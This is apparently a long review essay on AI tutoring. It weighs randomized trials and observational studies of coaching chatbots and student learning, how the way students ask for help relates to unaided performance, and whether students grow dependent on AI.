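In a World Bank trial in Nigeria, reported in *From chalkboards to chatbots* (De Simone et al., 2025), students used ordinary GPT-4 under teachers' guidance. *AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning Without Crowding Out Reading Effort* (Fischer, Rau and Rilke, 2025) describes the result as a gain that depended on teacher guidance, alignment with the curriculum and structured prompts. The Sierra Leone program also had all three, which makes it harder to attribute its results to the coaching mode.

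A teacher can use a chatbot as a coach by deciding what students ask it and what they do with the reply. Students who have to discuss an explanation afterwards have a reason to read it, even if the chatbot would have solved the problem on request. So the gains in Sierra Leone might have been similar with ordinary Gemini. But students don't always need guidance to learn with a chatbot, since the Middlebury undergraduates learned more about unfamiliar topics using ChatGPT as they liked.

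An earlier trial in Ghana tested Rori, a mathematics tutor on WhatsApp, during study hall. According to *Five recent AI tutoring studies*, students with Rori improved by 5.13 points on a 35-question test over eight months, and the comparison group improved by 2.12. The trial began with 637 students, but the results exclude a quarter of them because of irregular attendance, so the gain applies to students who kept coming to school.

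### Human tutors who checked the AI's messages

In *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), Google's LearnLM team and Eedi tested a coaching model with much closer supervision. Eedi runs a mathematics platform that many British secondary schools use. In the trial, 165 students aged 13 to 15 in five schools used the platform for about an hour a week over seven weeks.

When a student got the first question on a topic wrong, the platform offered one of three kinds of help. The researchers randomly assigned 91 students to receive hints that Eedi had written in advance for each common mistake. The other 74 got live text chats. For each chat, the platform randomly chose either a human tutor working alone or LearnLM with a human tutor checking its messages. Students could not tell which kind of tutor they had.

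LearnLM had instructions to ask questions that would lead students to find their own mistake, without revealing the answer. It also received the question, the student's wrong answer and an explanation of the likely misunderstanding. The human tutor could approve, edit or replace each message before the student saw it.

| Success rate | Written hint | Human tutor | LearnLM, checked by a tutor |
|---|---|---|---|
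| Same question, second try | 65.4% | 91.2% | 93.0% |
| Any later question on the topic | 86.8% | 94.9% | 95.4% |
| First question on the next topic | 56.2% | 60.7% | 66.2% |

The last row is the best measure of learning, because students answered that question before getting any help with it. The second try is a weaker measure, because students had just worked on the same question in a conversation.

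Students did 5.5 percentage points better on the next topic after working with LearnLM than after working with human tutors, but the 95% interval runs from 1.4 points worse to 12.4 points better. LearnLM's 10-point lead over written hints is much more certain. A single multiple-choice question on a related topic, often minutes later, is a modest test of learning. The researchers also can't estimate the effect of using LearnLM for months, because the same students switched between LearnLM and human tutors.

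Tutors approved about three-quarters of LearnLM's 3,617 messages unchanged or with a change of one or two characters, and a review found only five factual errors. Tutors adjusted the pace in 44% of the messages they rewrote, often because the model kept asking questions after the student had lost patience. One tutor described a typical student's reaction as "No, I've got it. I know what I'm doing. Can I go now?"

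Without the tutors, students would also have received those extra questions. The trial therefore supports using an AI coach supervised by a person, and the results might have been worse without that supervision.

All three kinds of help in this trial, including the written hints, count as coaching. The comparison suggests that a conversation about a student's mistake works better than a prepared hint, though the conversations presumably also took longer. Nobody received direct answers, so the trial can't show whether withholding them helped.

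### Studying for a test with an AI tutor

College students studying alone lack this supervision. OpenAI's *New tools for understanding AI and learning outcomes* (2026) describes a randomized trial that tested study mode on more than 300 students preparing for exams in neuroscience and microeconomics. One group used ordinary online resources such as Google Search and YouTube, with AI summaries turned off. Two other groups used different versions of study mode in sessions of about 40 minutes.

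Students assigned to study mode scored about 15% higher than the comparison group in microeconomics. They also scored higher in neuroscience, but that difference could easily have been due to chance. Technical problems reduced study time for some students with study mode, which may have weakened the neuroscience result.

The 15% gain is relative, so it would mean 6 points if the comparison group averaged 40 out of 100, or 9 points if it averaged 60. OpenAI announced the results in March 2026 while its analysis was still underway. It did not report the group sizes, the spread of scores or the time between studying and the exam, which makes it hard to compare the gain with those in other trials. OpenAI is also studying longer-term effects with researchers in Estonia, where nearly 20,000 students aged 16 to 18 are taking part.

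The more basic limitation is that no group had ordinary ChatGPT. Students could have done better with study mode because it withheld answers, explained economics well, or let them study faster in one conversation than by reading a dozen search results.

A smaller trial at Harvard found a larger gain. *AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning* (Kestin, Miller and colleagues, 2025) compared an AI tutor with physics classes that already used active learning, in which students work on problems instead of only listening. The tutor took students through the material one step at a time and told them to try each problem first. The Hechinger Report wrote that students learned more than twice as much with the tutor, in less time.

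The Harvard study was a demanding test because it compared the tutor with active classes, which usually teach more than lectures. But fewer than 200 students took part, all at a highly selective university. The tutor also let students work at their own speed in their dorms, which may have helped as much as the coaching did.

In a test closer to ordinary exam preparation, Fischer and colleagues had 334 university students study for an exam, with a reward for good scores, using either a textbook alone or a textbook and an AI tutor. Access to the tutor raised scores by 0.23 SD. Some students had to read on their own before they could open the tutor, and they did significantly worse than students who could use it throughout. Coaching tutors often ask students to try first, but this result suggests that making them start alone doesn't always help.

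Another trial from September 2026, *When AI Tutors Speak* by Yang, Van Alstyne and Dellarocas, provides less evidence about coaching. Students assigned to a structured AI tutor gained 6.63 more points on a 55-point test (12% of the full scale) than a group without access to it, according to Stanford SCALE's *Research Study Repository*. This supports using a structured tutor over having none, but because the comparison group had no tutor, the trial can't show which part of the structure helped.

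*StudentBench* (Northcutt, Hasmani and colleagues, 2026) compared AI tutoring, expert human tutoring and no tutoring for the GRE, a test for admission to graduate school. Students with AI tutors and students with human tutors made statistically equivalent gains on the combined test. That is impressive for the AI tutors, but it isn't evidence for any particular way of tutoring, because a human can also coach badly or give away answers.

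### Lower grades at the University of Maryland

The worst result in a large trial came from a tutor that the University of Maryland built. Liu, Sweet and colleagues, in *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*, studied 2,379 undergraduates and 30 instructors in several disciplines. Among sections of the same course, students with access to the tutor got final grades 0.37 SD lower than students without it, and their activity on the course website was 0.90 SD lower.

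Across all courses, grades dropped by 0.29 SD, which was not statistically significant at the usual threshold. The abstract of the October 2026 working paper, *The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring on Student Performance and Engagement*, gives only the larger figure. Comparing sections of the same course is reasonable, since an organic chemistry grade means something different from a history grade, but it leaves fewer sections to compare.

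It isn't clear how much the tutor coached. The university describes it as a study assistant, and an assistant that answers course questions may or may not withhold homework solutions. Even knowing exactly how it taught would not explain much of the result, because only 15% of the students in the study used it (Palmer, 2026, *Maryland AI Research Raised More Questions Than Answers*).

Suppose 15% of the students with access used the tutor and it affected nobody else. To lower the average grade by 0.37 SD, users would have had to lose about 2.5 SD on average, enough to drop an average student below the 1st percentile. If the 15% is instead a share of everyone in the study, and half of them had access, the average loss per user would still be about 1.2 SD. Neither loss is believable for an optional study aid, so bad conversations with the AI can't be the main cause.

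Liu, Sweet and colleagues suggest that introducing a tutor may reduce students' engagement with other learning activities. Even students who never open the tutor could engage less, if they put off work because they expect help later. Instructors might also have posted fewer activities once their students had a tutor. Where participation counts toward the grade, less activity on the course website would lower grades even if students knew just as much.

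Chance differences between sections are another possible explanation, since with only 30 instructors, a few who grade strictly or rarely use the course website could move the averages considerably. Final grades also usually include homework that students do with notes, friends or other chatbots, so they measure unaided performance less directly than a supervised exam does.

Barshay reported that the tutor had undermined students' engagement and hurt their grades. *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?*, a commentary by an education professor (Bartanen, 2026), called the study important but questioned that interpretation. The trial is a good reason not to assume that adding a tutor to a course is harmless, but it is weak evidence against coaching because most of the students were never coached. The University of Maryland is holding off on a wider release, which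 seems wise until someone can explain the drop.

*A Randomized Controlled Trial of GenAI Tutors on Student Learning* reports a test of an AI tutor in a university marketing course. Students with the tutor did not differ significantly from the comparison group in performance, interest or confidence, and those who used it more often did no better than those who used it less.

### Tutors that instructors designed for their own courses

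Li, Bray and colleagues (2026) got a much better result in *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities*. They invited instructors in applied subjects such as statistics and data analysis to design AI tools for their own courses. The trial covered 7,200 students in 55 classes over three semesters. They randomly chose which classes would introduce their tools immediately and which would wait a term.

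They then compared how exam scores had changed from previous years in the two groups. Scores rose by 0.32 SD more in classes that had introduced the tools (95% confidence interval 0.06 to 0.59). When each class was weighted equally, the gain was 0.26 SD. Students took the exams in person under supervision, so the scores measure what they could do without AI.

The researchers dropped ten class-terms (a class in one term) in which students might have used AI during exams. They had not planned to do so, and with only 44 class-terms from the trial left in the main analysis, dropping ten can affect the results. It was still sensible, since including those exams would have mixed assisted and unaided performance.

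Only some of the tools were coaches. In 19 classes, instructors built coaching agents that questioned students, and in 18 they built tutors for practice, exam preparation and feedback. Others built simulations, characters for students to interview, or tools for finding course materials. Most classes combined several types. Li, Bray and colleagues say most instructors had students attempt problems and explain their reasoning before seeing answers. The trial was too small to tell which tools worked.

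The students' comments suggest another plausible explanation for the higher exam scores, which is more practice on the right material. When asked what they valued most, 49% of respondents mentioned practice and exam preparation, and one praised the "endless problems". Only 2% mentioned support for critical thinking, the category that included getting hints instead of answers. Students don't always know what helps them, though, as the Turkish trial showed.

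Instructors also knew the exams well and could build practice tools that matched them. That is a legitimate way to teach, but it may produce larger gains on those exams than a standardized test would show. The tools also did not always coach as intended. One instructor changed the prompt several times but could not stop the AI from answering the discussion questions.

Li, Bray and colleagues say their results differed from the Turkish and Maryland results because instructors controlled the tutor's design. Instructors know where their students get stuck, but GPT Tutor in Turkey drew on teachers' knowledge too, and it did not raise exam scores. The 19-university trial lasted whole terms and let students practice outside class, which might also explain the difference. To test the effect of instructors' control directly, researchers would have to give some instructors a finished tutor and let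 others design their own.

### How much credit coaching deserves

The main trials differ in who supervised the students, how they affected study time and who ran them.

| Trial | Supervision | Time | Who ran it | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sierra Leone | Teachers led every lesson | Replaced standard lessons, with some probable extra use | Google and Fab AI, with outside tests | +0.26 SD |
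| LearnLM with Eedi | Human tutors checked every message | A chat in place of a short hint | Google and Eedi | +10 points over hints on the next topic |
| Study mode | Students worked alone | Sessions of about 40 minutes | OpenAI | About 15% higher in microeconomics, no clear gain in neuroscience |
| University of Maryland | Optional use | Less activity on the course website | The university's own researchers | −0.37 SD in sections of the same course |
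| 19 universities | Instructors designed the tools | No detectable change in recorded activity | Researchers at the participating universities | +0.32 SD |

Supervised students tended to do better in these studies, but supervision doesn't fully explain the results. Students with study mode improved in microeconomics without a teacher, and the Harvard students also improved while working without one in their dorms. Like the classes in Sierra Leone, both groups had a set time to use the tutor on a particular topic. Students at Maryland had a tutor available all term and mostly didn't use it. Having a set task and time may matter more than having an adult present, although no trial has tested the two separately.

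Differences in study time can bias the comparison in either direction. Students may study longer with a tutor they enjoy, as may have happened in Sierra Leone. But a tutor can also reduce how much they practise, as ChatGPT did in Nottingham. In Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues' *Making AI Tutoring Productive* (2026), middle school students with AI support attempted fewer questions but answered them more accurately. Reporting only session length would not show this trade-off.

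Companies that sell or promote the tutors ran three of the four trials in the table that found gains, which is a reason for caution. But commercial interest is unlikely to explain all the gains, since university researchers found a similar effect across 19 institutions. Google and OpenAI also reported disappointing results, in grade 7 and in neuroscience. The bigger risk is that companies publish their successful trials sooner or in more detail than their failures, and outsiders can't easily check whether they do.

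None of the five trials compared a tutor that withheld answers with the same tutor when answers were available. The Eedi trial comes closest to showing that a specific feature of coaching helps, because it found that a conversation about the student's own mistake worked better than a prepared hint. The trials in Turkey and at the Chinese universities remain better evidence on the effect of withholding answers, although their samples were much smaller than that of the 19-university trial. Google could run a stronger test by repeating the Sierra Leone program with the same teachers' lesson plans and the same pairs, but letting half of the classrooms use ordinary Gemini.

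## Which ways of asking for help go with doing well alone?

People who tell an AI what they are thinking tend to do better alone afterwards than people who ask it for the solution. Li and colleagues found this among adults solving board-game puzzles. In a separate experiment, students who tried problems before asking the AI, or who checked its answers, did better on an exam than students who copied. But participants in these studies chose how to ask, so differences in ability or motivation could explain the results. The few experiments that steer how people ask have had mixed results.

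### Thinking aloud over a game board

Li and colleagues recruited adults online who could write a decent prompt and did not consider themselves skilled at the game. Their assistant, GPT-5.5, always had access to the best next move. It was instructed to coach but could give a direct answer to anyone who asked for one. Each participant made one move before the assistant appeared, finished the puzzle with its help, and then played new positions alone.

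The Connect Four study covered 139 people, who sent only two or three messages each on average. Those who later found most of the best moves alone had used a larger share of their messages to think aloud, stating their own reasoning, as in "If I go there, they can block my existing diagonal three." The researchers had compared every type of message, so this finding could have been due to chance. They then tested two types, thinking aloud and asking for the solution, in a second game.

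That game was Othello, in which players flip each other's discs and whoever has more of the 64 discs at the end wins. This time, 111 people had to send at least five messages during the first puzzle and then played two more alone. The table shows how the share of each type of message correlated with the number of discs people held. A correlation runs from −1 to +1, with 0 meaning no relationship.

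| Type of message | Assisted score | Unaided score |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking aloud | −0.05 | +0.36 |
| Asking for the solution | +0.38 | −0.22 |

The 95% confidence intervals for the correlations with unaided scores were 0.20 to 0.50 for thinking aloud and −0.40 to −0.03 for asking for the solution. Both relationships are modest: squaring the correlations suggests that thinking aloud accounts for about 13% of the variation in how people ranked when working alone, and asking for the solution accounts for about 5%.

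Assisted and unaided scores also correlated negatively (−0.307) among the 97 people who finished every puzzle, meaning that people who did better with the assistant tended to do worse without it. The assistant knew the best move, and anyone could raise their assisted score by asking for it, so that score partly measured how often people asked.

The researchers picked two participants as extreme cases, so most people's results were less dramatic. One opened with "where?!" and then typed "now?" four times in a conversation that lasted 68 seconds. This person narrowly won the assisted game with 33 discs, then averaged 24 alone. The other never asked for a move, but did ask whether edge squares were usually better than middle ones. That participant complained that the assistant was unhelpful and lost the assisted game badly, with 19 discs, but then averaged 36 alone, which tied for the highest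 score in the study.

A comparison group of 100 people played all three Othello puzzles without AI. On the last two, people who had used the assistant held on average only 0.25 more discs than this group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Those who had thought aloud in at least 40% of their messages held 1.78 more. Li and colleagues interpret this as a gain among the people who reasoned most. But they are comparing a selected group with everyone who played without AI, including people who would also have reasoned carefully if given an assistant.

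### How the request shapes the reply

An invented example shows why the wording might matter. A coat costs $80 after a 20% discount, and two people want to know the original price. One types "original price?" and the AI replies that it was $100, so this person moves on to the next problem and types "now?"

The other person writes that adding 20% to $80 gives $96, but taking 20% off $96 gives $76.80, and asks what went wrong. The AI explains that the store took 20% off the original price, so adding 20% of the sale price can't undo it. It asks what percentage of the original price is left. The person says 80%, divides $80 by 0.8 and gets $100.

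Later, both have to work out alone the original price of a phone that costs $90 after a 25% discount. The second person can divide 90 by 0.75 to get $120, but the first has only seen the correct answer to a question about a coat, which may not be enough to solve this one.

The second person showed their work, which gave the AI a mistake to correct. Similarly, a participant in the Othello study proposed a square because it would win the most pieces, and insisted that the opponent couldn't take the corner beside it. The assistant pointed out that the opponent could capture diagonally, which the participant had not realized. A message like "where?!" could not have revealed that misunderstanding.

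Li and colleagues also tested the effect of wording directly by rewriting real messages and sending both versions to the assistant, with the board and the earlier conversation unchanged. Turning a question about a particular move, such as "Would a7 be a good move now?", into a request for the best move raised the share of replies that gave the best move from 46% to 94%. Asking about the move just played, instead of the next one, raised the share of replies that described the position from 16% to 94%. Replies from three other AI models changed in the same direction. This is good evidence that people's requests change the help they get, but it can't show that the different help changes what people learn, because nobody played a puzzle after reading the rewritten exchanges.

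Sharing a thought doesn't guarantee coaching, either. Some participants proposed a move and asked for approval, as in "thinking c8, is that any good?" The odds of a direct answer were almost seven times as high after these messages as after other kinds of thinking aloud. Similarly, someone who tells an AI "I got $96, is that right?" may just be told that the coat cost $100. Direct answers were less likely after questions about why something had happened or what would follow from a move. The researchers could not tell whether any kind of thinking aloud went with better unaided scores than another, because most participants did too little thinking aloud.

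An ordinary chatbot rarely coaches people who don't ask for it. *The StudyChat Dataset* (McNichols, Ikram and Lan, 2025) presents conversations between 203 students in an AI course at the University of Massachusetts Amherst and a chatbot that had no instructions about how to teach. *LLM Pedagogical Behavior in AI Tutoring Interactions* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2026) sorts 14,637 of the chatbot's replies by how much help they gave. About 55% were complete solutions and 40% were explanations. Only about 2% were prompts for the student to reason or try something, and 0.3% were hints.

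### A chatbot and a proof reviewer

Chen, Judicke and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting or Replacing Students' Reasoning?*, studied two tools in a proof-writing course at Carnegie Mellon University. One was a chatbot instructed to ask questions, give hints and avoid complete answers. The other was a proof reviewer that commented only after a student submitted a written attempt.

The researchers randomly assigned 75 students to get access to both tools after the first midterm and 78 to wait until after the second. While only the early group had access, it scored 2.56 points higher on homework (95% confidence interval 0.17 to 4.94). On the second midterm, which everyone took without AI, the early group scored 2.47 points lower after adjustment for the first midterm (95% confidence interval 5.60 points lower to 0.66 points higher). The tools may therefore have lowered exam scores or had no effect,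 but a gain of even one point is unlikely.

This part of the study was randomized, but it can't separate the effects of the two tools because students got them together. To separate them, Chen and colleagues looked at the weeks before the third midterm, when everyone could use both. Students who sent the chatbot more messages scored lower on the exam, by 3.02 points for every 100 messages (95% confidence interval 0.36 to 5.67). Students who used the proof reviewer more scored slightly higher, by 0.084 points per submission, but this difference could easily have been due to chance.

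Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the two results don't establish that the tools had different effects. The results therefore don't show that the reviewer was better because it made students try first, and the recommendation against using an open-ended chatbot as a tutor goes further than the evidence. A chatbot message can be as short as "I am not sure", while a submission to the reviewer contains a whole attempt, so the figures per message and per submission aren't comparable. Students also chose which tool to use and how much to use it.

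The chatbot records show how a student can get a coach to supply answers. When the chatbot responded to a divisibility problem with guiding questions, the student wrote "I don't know, tell me," and then "Tell me the answer." Each time, the chatbot supplied more of the proof but still asked the student to explain it.

Explaining one's reasoning is of limited use if the AI misdiagnoses the mistake. Another student asked for help in the way these studies support, laying out each step of a failed attempt to count the five-card hands with exactly two jacks. It did not help, because the chatbot replied that the method counted some hands more than once. The method actually left some hands out, because it required the other three cards to have different ranks.

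### Students who tried first or checked the answers

Yi, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Learning behavior accounts for background-related advantage in AI-assisted education*, taught 318 university students the basics of game theory or Python in a session of about 100 minutes. They randomly gave two-thirds of the students access to GPT-4o for studying, doing an assignment and reviewing. All the students then took a 20-minute exam without GPT-4o.

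The researchers sorted the 212 students with access to AI by what they did during the assignment. Some mostly tried problems before asking for help, some questioned or checked the AI's answers, and some corrected its mistakes. All three groups tended to score higher on the exam than students without AI, although only 12 students were in the group that questioned or checked answers. Students who mainly copied the AI's answers showed little or no benefit on the exam, though copying had helped them on the assignment. Those who ignored the AI scored about the same as students who never had it.

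Some of this is unsurprising given how the researchers defined the groups. To count as correcting the AI, a student had to produce the right answer after the AI had given a wrong one. Anyone who can do this already understands the problem and will probably do well on an exam that tests the same ideas minutes later. A student who suspected a mistake but couldn't fix it would not have been in that group.

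Copying may also have been a response to the task rather than a stable habit. About a third of students took an answer from the AI before making a real attempt at the first game theory problem, and more than 80% did so on the last. The assignment lasted only 20 minutes, and students complained that this was too short. Students who found the material hard would have run out of time sooner and had more reason to copy.

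Checking AI answers may not help students when a teacher assigns it. In a randomized trial by Dickey and colleagues, *Is Solving Better Than Evaluating GenAI Solutions?* (2026), having students evaluate AI solutions made no significant difference to their exam scores, according to Stanford SCALE.

### Why good questions may be a sign of good students

Someone who half understands percentages can say that $96 doesn't work, but someone who has no idea where to start may only be able to ask "original price?" The second person would probably do worse on the phone problem whatever the AI had told them. If so, thinking aloud is a sign of ability and does not itself improve unaided performance.

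Motivation could produce the same pattern. Someone who wants to get better at Othello will probably explain their ideas to the assistant and also concentrate harder when they play without it, while someone who wants to finish and get paid may type "now?" and then rush the last two games. Getting the second person to write more thoughtful messages would not necessarily make them care about the result.

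Li and colleagues tried to rule out differences in ability using three measures taken before the assistant appeared: whether a person's first move was the best one, how confident they were in it, and how they rated their own skill. Adjusting for these barely changed the relationship between thinking aloud and unaided scores. But the measures were poor. Even among people who never had AI, they did not predict scores on the last two Othello puzzles, and the researchers had already excluded the most skilled players. The researchers also did not measure how closely people tended to pay attention to the board.

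There is better evidence against the idea that people who thought aloud scored higher just because they wrote more. Among people who wrote messages of similar length, thinking aloud still had a correlation of +0.29 with unaided scores. Message length had no clear correlation with those scores among people who thought aloud equally often.

The evidence against asking for solutions is weaker. Once the researchers controlled for thinking aloud, asking for solutions was no longer statistically significantly related to unaided scores. In Connect Four, the people who did well alone also asked for solutions, but they were more likely to include their own reasoning when they did. People's contributions to the conversation may therefore matter more than whether they ask for the answer.

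Chen and colleagues took into account students' scores on the second midterm and their surveyed confidence about the course. This mattered because less confident students used both tools more. Among students with the same midterm score, those one point higher on the seven-point confidence scale sent 39% fewer chatbot messages. However, the researchers measured both confidence and grades before the weeks in question. A student who had done well until then but got lost on a new topic might send dozens of messages and then fail the questions on that topic, which would look in the data like harm caused by the chatbot.

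In their experiment, Yi and colleagues divided students into three levels of prior knowledge, based on a short quiz before the lesson. In game theory, students were about 16 percentage points more likely to try first, check or correct with each higher level. Among students with similar prior knowledge, these habits explained about 3% of the variation in exam scores in game theory and 16% in Python. The researchers did not adjust for motivation, and they describe these results as observational.

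The same caution applies to the fraction experiment by Liu and colleagues, in which adults who took hints did better alone than adults who took answers. It also applies to studies that group software developers by how they use AI.

Conversation records also make it easy to find patterns that are due to chance. McNichols and colleagues tested whether 39 categories of student message predicted scores on assignments and exams. Of about 700 comparisons, 20 were statistically significant, but chance alone would produce about 35 at the usual threshold. The finding that students who asked more conceptual questions did better on an exam is plausible but may be due to chance, as may the finding that students who thanked the chatbot more did worse on the final exam. The Othello results are more trustworthy in this respect because the researchers had chosen the two types of message to test after the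 Connect Four study.

When Lee and colleagues reanalyzed the Massachusetts data, the amount of help in the chatbot's replies explained only another 1 to 2 percentage points of the variation in exam scores, after they accounted for students' earlier scores and the types of message they sent. None of these increases was statistically significant. This doesn't show that coaching and direct answers are equally good, because nearly all the replies were explanations or solutions and there was hardly any coaching to compare them with.

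### Testing whether asking differently helps

Researchers could test whether thinking aloud helps by randomly assigning people to do it. Li and colleagues suggest this, along with a proper test of skill before people get access to the assistant. One group could use the AI freely, while another wrote down its reasoning before every request. If the second group did better without the AI afterward, that would show that the way people ask matters. If its messages looked just like those of the successful Othello players but its scores did not improve, the original pattern probably came from differences between the players, not from how they asked.

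A third group could write down its reasoning without the AI seeing it. Putting a thought into words might help even if nobody answers, as research on self-explanation suggests. If this group did as well as the one whose reasoning the AI could read, the benefit would come from explaining and not from better replies.

*Reflective Dialogue or Prompt Refinement?* (Brender, El-Hamamsy and colleagues, 2026) is the closest existing experiment. It randomly assigned graduate students in a Swiss robotics course to one of two AI tutors for three lab sessions. One tutor helped only after the student wrote a clear request that showed some reasoning or asked a focused conceptual question, and it suggested improved versions of the request. The other accepted any request and replied with questions.

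By the third session, the 66 remaining students made similar kinds of requests whichever tutor they had. The students whose tutor asked questions improved 0.72 SD more on that session's tests. But they had started 0.52 SD behind, so they finished only about 0.20 SD ahead. A group that starts low by chance also tends to catch up anyway. Neither of the first two sessions showed a difference in learning.

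During a later project, students who had used the questioning tutor were more likely to ask an unrestricted chatbot for explanations. This suggests that being coached may teach people to ask for coaching, although only 52 students volunteered to use that chatbot. No group used an ordinary chatbot in the lab sessions, so the experiment can't show whether practice at writing better requests helps more than no training.

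## Do users become more dependent over time?

More students now seem to take answers from AI, and students in one Chinese county outsourced more of their homework during their first six months of using it. There is weaker evidence that people come to need more and more help, or that they lose abilities they already had. Very few studies follow the same people for months, so almost nothing is known about whether coached users become dependent. Most of the long-run evidence comes from students who probably used ordinary chatbots without instruction.

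### Three different claims

"People are becoming more dependent on AI" can mean that more people take answers from it, that each person asks for more help the longer they use it, or that each person gets worse at working alone.

Suppose 20 of a school's 100 students copy answers from a chatbot in September, and 60 do so in June. Three times as many students now copy, but the original 20 may copy no more than before. A student who goes from copying two problems a week to ten is using the chatbot more, but may still be able to solve the problems alone. Only a test without AI can show whether the student's ability has changed.

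Researchers can use surveys or platform records to measure the spread of AI use, even if the students differ each year. But they have to follow the same students over time to show that individuals are using AI more or losing ability. They also need a comparison group because students normally keep learning, so a student who stays at the same level all year may have fallen behind classmates without losing any ability.

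### Millions of math problems after ChatGPT

*Faster Completion, Less Learning* (Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues, 2026) uses 3.2 million records of students learning on ALEKS, an online mathematics platform with more than four million students a year. The records run from 2015 to 2025 and include eleven quarters after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022.

ALEKS can't detect whether a student has a chatbot open in another window, so the researchers compared word problems with graph problems. Students can paste a word problem into a chatbot and copy back the answer within seconds. A chatbot is much less convenient for graph problems, which require students to read a plot and move parts of it with ALEKS's own tools. Better teaching or faster software should save time on both kinds, while chatbots should mostly save time on word problems.

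For example, suppose word problems and graph problems both take four minutes before ChatGPT. If word problems later take three minutes and graph problems still take four, the relative drop is 25%. If both take three minutes, there is no relative drop, and something other than chatbots probably explains the shorter times.

| Students | Change in time on word problems, relative to graph problems | 95% confidence interval |
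|---|---|---|
| Grade 5 | −1% | −9% to +7% |
| Middle school | −9% | −15% to −3% |
| High school | −31% | −37% to −25% |
| College | −27% | −34% to −19% |

Time on graph problems hardly changed. The drops were larger among older students, who usually work with less supervision and have easier access to chatbots. This pattern is consistent with AI being the cause.

The researchers calculated these percentages for the end of the period, assuming that the gap widened steadily. Among college students it widened by 2.8% per quarter, which compounds to 27% over eleven quarters. When they instead assumed a single drop at ChatGPT's release, they got 10% for college students and 14% for high school students, which are closer to averages over the whole period.

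The best evidence that AI caused the change comes from 12.2 million response times on a placement test that more than 400 American colleges use to assign students to mathematics courses. On unsupervised tests, time on word problems fell by 12% relative to graph problems. On supervised tests it did not change, with a confidence interval from 3% less time to 3% more. If students had become faster at solving word problems themselves, they should have been faster under supervision too.

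These results support the claim that students now hand more work to AI. But the researchers compared quarterly averages instead of tracking individuals, so they can't tell whether more students began using chatbots or the same students pasted in more problems.

### Did the ALEKS students know less?

After a first placement test, students can practice in ALEKS and retake the test. Rismanchian and colleagues analyzed only the questions that ALEKS had assigned at random in supervised retakes. Over the eleven quarters, the odds of a correct answer to a word problem fell by 25% relative to graph problems (95% confidence interval 2% to 44%).

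The odds are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong. A student who gets 80% of questions right has odds of 4 to 1. Cutting those odds by 25% makes them 3 to 1, or 75% right. Barshay's FutureEd column *Math Students May Learn Less Using AI* described the result as a fall from about 80% to 60% correct, but that would cut the odds by more than 60%.

This part of the study is also much smaller than the part on study time. It uses 6,698 answers to 66 questions over 22 quarters, or about five answers per question per quarter. If the researchers assume a single drop instead of a steady decline, the estimate is 18% and is no longer statistically significant at the usual threshold.

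On unsupervised retakes, the odds of a correct answer to a word problem rose by 85%. Rismanchian and colleagues argue that AI use explains both this rise and the fall in supervised scores, because students could get answers from a chatbot only when unsupervised. The rise is good evidence that students used AI on unsupervised tests, but it doesn't show why supervised scores fell. If students' reading had weakened after the pandemic, for instance, they could have done worse on supervised word problems while AI raised their unsupervised scores.

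The researchers acknowledge that they can't follow any student from using AI while practicing to failing a supervised test. The study-time records and placement tests also come from different groups of students. The comparison is between students who took the test in 2025 and students who took it years earlier, so even if AI caused the whole drop, it can't show that any one student got worse.

Four of the five researchers work for McGraw Hill, which owns ALEKS, and the fifth has been an intern there. The results would hardly help sell online homework, but outsiders would need the data to check them, and the researchers offer it on request. A language model sorted the problems into the two kinds and agreed with one of the researchers on 86 of 100 test cases. Sorting mistakes would probably make the gap look smaller than it is, as would students using newer AI models to solve graph problems.

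### Following students in a Chinese county

A Chinese study, *The Generative AI Learning Penalty*, comes closer to showing what happens to individual students. It is a June 2026 working paper by Strömberg, Lei and Wu. The World Bank's *World Development Report 2026*, published in August 2026, cites it, according to Straight Arrow's *Is AI helping students learn*.

The study covers 26,811 students in grades 7 to 12 at nine schools in one county in central China, about 90% of the county's secondary students. In a June 2025 survey, the students reported when they had first used generative AI. The local education bureau supplied their homework scores, homework completion times, and results on monthly closed-book exams and on entrance exams for high school and college. The data span 30 months from September 2022, but only the 8,466 students in grades 9 and 12 had three school years of records.

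Strömberg and colleagues measured how each student's results changed after the student started using AI, and compared this with changes over the same months among students who never started. The researchers didn't assign students to use AI, but the two groups had almost the same scores and trends beforehand, which makes the comparison more credible.

| Outcome | Time since starting to use AI | Change relative to students who never used it |
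|---|---|---|
| Homework scores | 6–10 months | +18% |
| Time per homework assignment | 6–10 months | −19 minutes, from about 64 |
| Monthly exams | 6–10 months | −20% |
| High school entrance exam | 2 years or more | −24% |
| College entrance exam | 2 years or more | −18% |

The score changes are percentages of the average score. Entrance exam scores were only about 7% lower across everyone who had started by June 2025, many of whom had started recently.

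The survey clearly shows that AI use spread, from almost no students in 2022 to about 80% in June 2025. AI probably often gave students answers too, though the survey did not record what they asked for. The researchers inferred this from how quickly students finished assignments. Students without AI generally needed at least 50 minutes per assignment, so an AI user who finished sooner had probably outsourced some of the work.

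By this measure, 58% of AI users were outsourcing homework, rising to 81% among those who had used AI for more than five months. The second group contains more early adopters, so the two figures don't describe the same students. But the researchers also tracked students' average homework time from the month they started using AI, and it fell for about six months before leveling off.

This is some of the best evidence that students hand over more work as they keep using AI. Strömberg and colleagues think the students were learning how to use the tools, which would explain why the change stopped after six months. If students had needed more and more help, their homework time would probably have kept falling, at least until they were copying everything.

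Cognitive Resonance's *the 50 percent problem*, a commentary on the study, overstates how common outsourcing was, putting the share of all students who fully outsourced their homework at about 50%. That figure applies only to AI users with more than five months' experience, and to assignments finished in under 45 minutes. Since about 80% of students used AI, the share of all students could be at most about 40%.

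### Lower scores are not always lost ability

Monthly exams in the Chinese schools mostly covered recent lessons, so students who outsourced their homework may have scored lower because they never learned the material.

Students' losses on entrance exams grew for about two years after they started using AI. This could happen even if they did not become more dependent, because the exams cover several years of lessons and a constant monthly harm would add up. Suppose an exam covers three years of lessons equally, and AI reduces what a student learns from each month's lessons by 20%. A student who started using AI six months before the exam would score about 3% lower than without AI, and one who started two years before would score about 13% lower.

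One result points to some recovery. Among students who had used AI for five months, the loss on monthly exams fell from about 25% in early 2023 to about 16% in June 2025. The loss shrank in much the same way among students who started in October 2022, even as they gained years of experience with AI. Strömberg and colleagues suggest that students or teachers adapted. The October 2022 group was small because few students used AI then, but the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that AI use steadily erodes the ability to learn.

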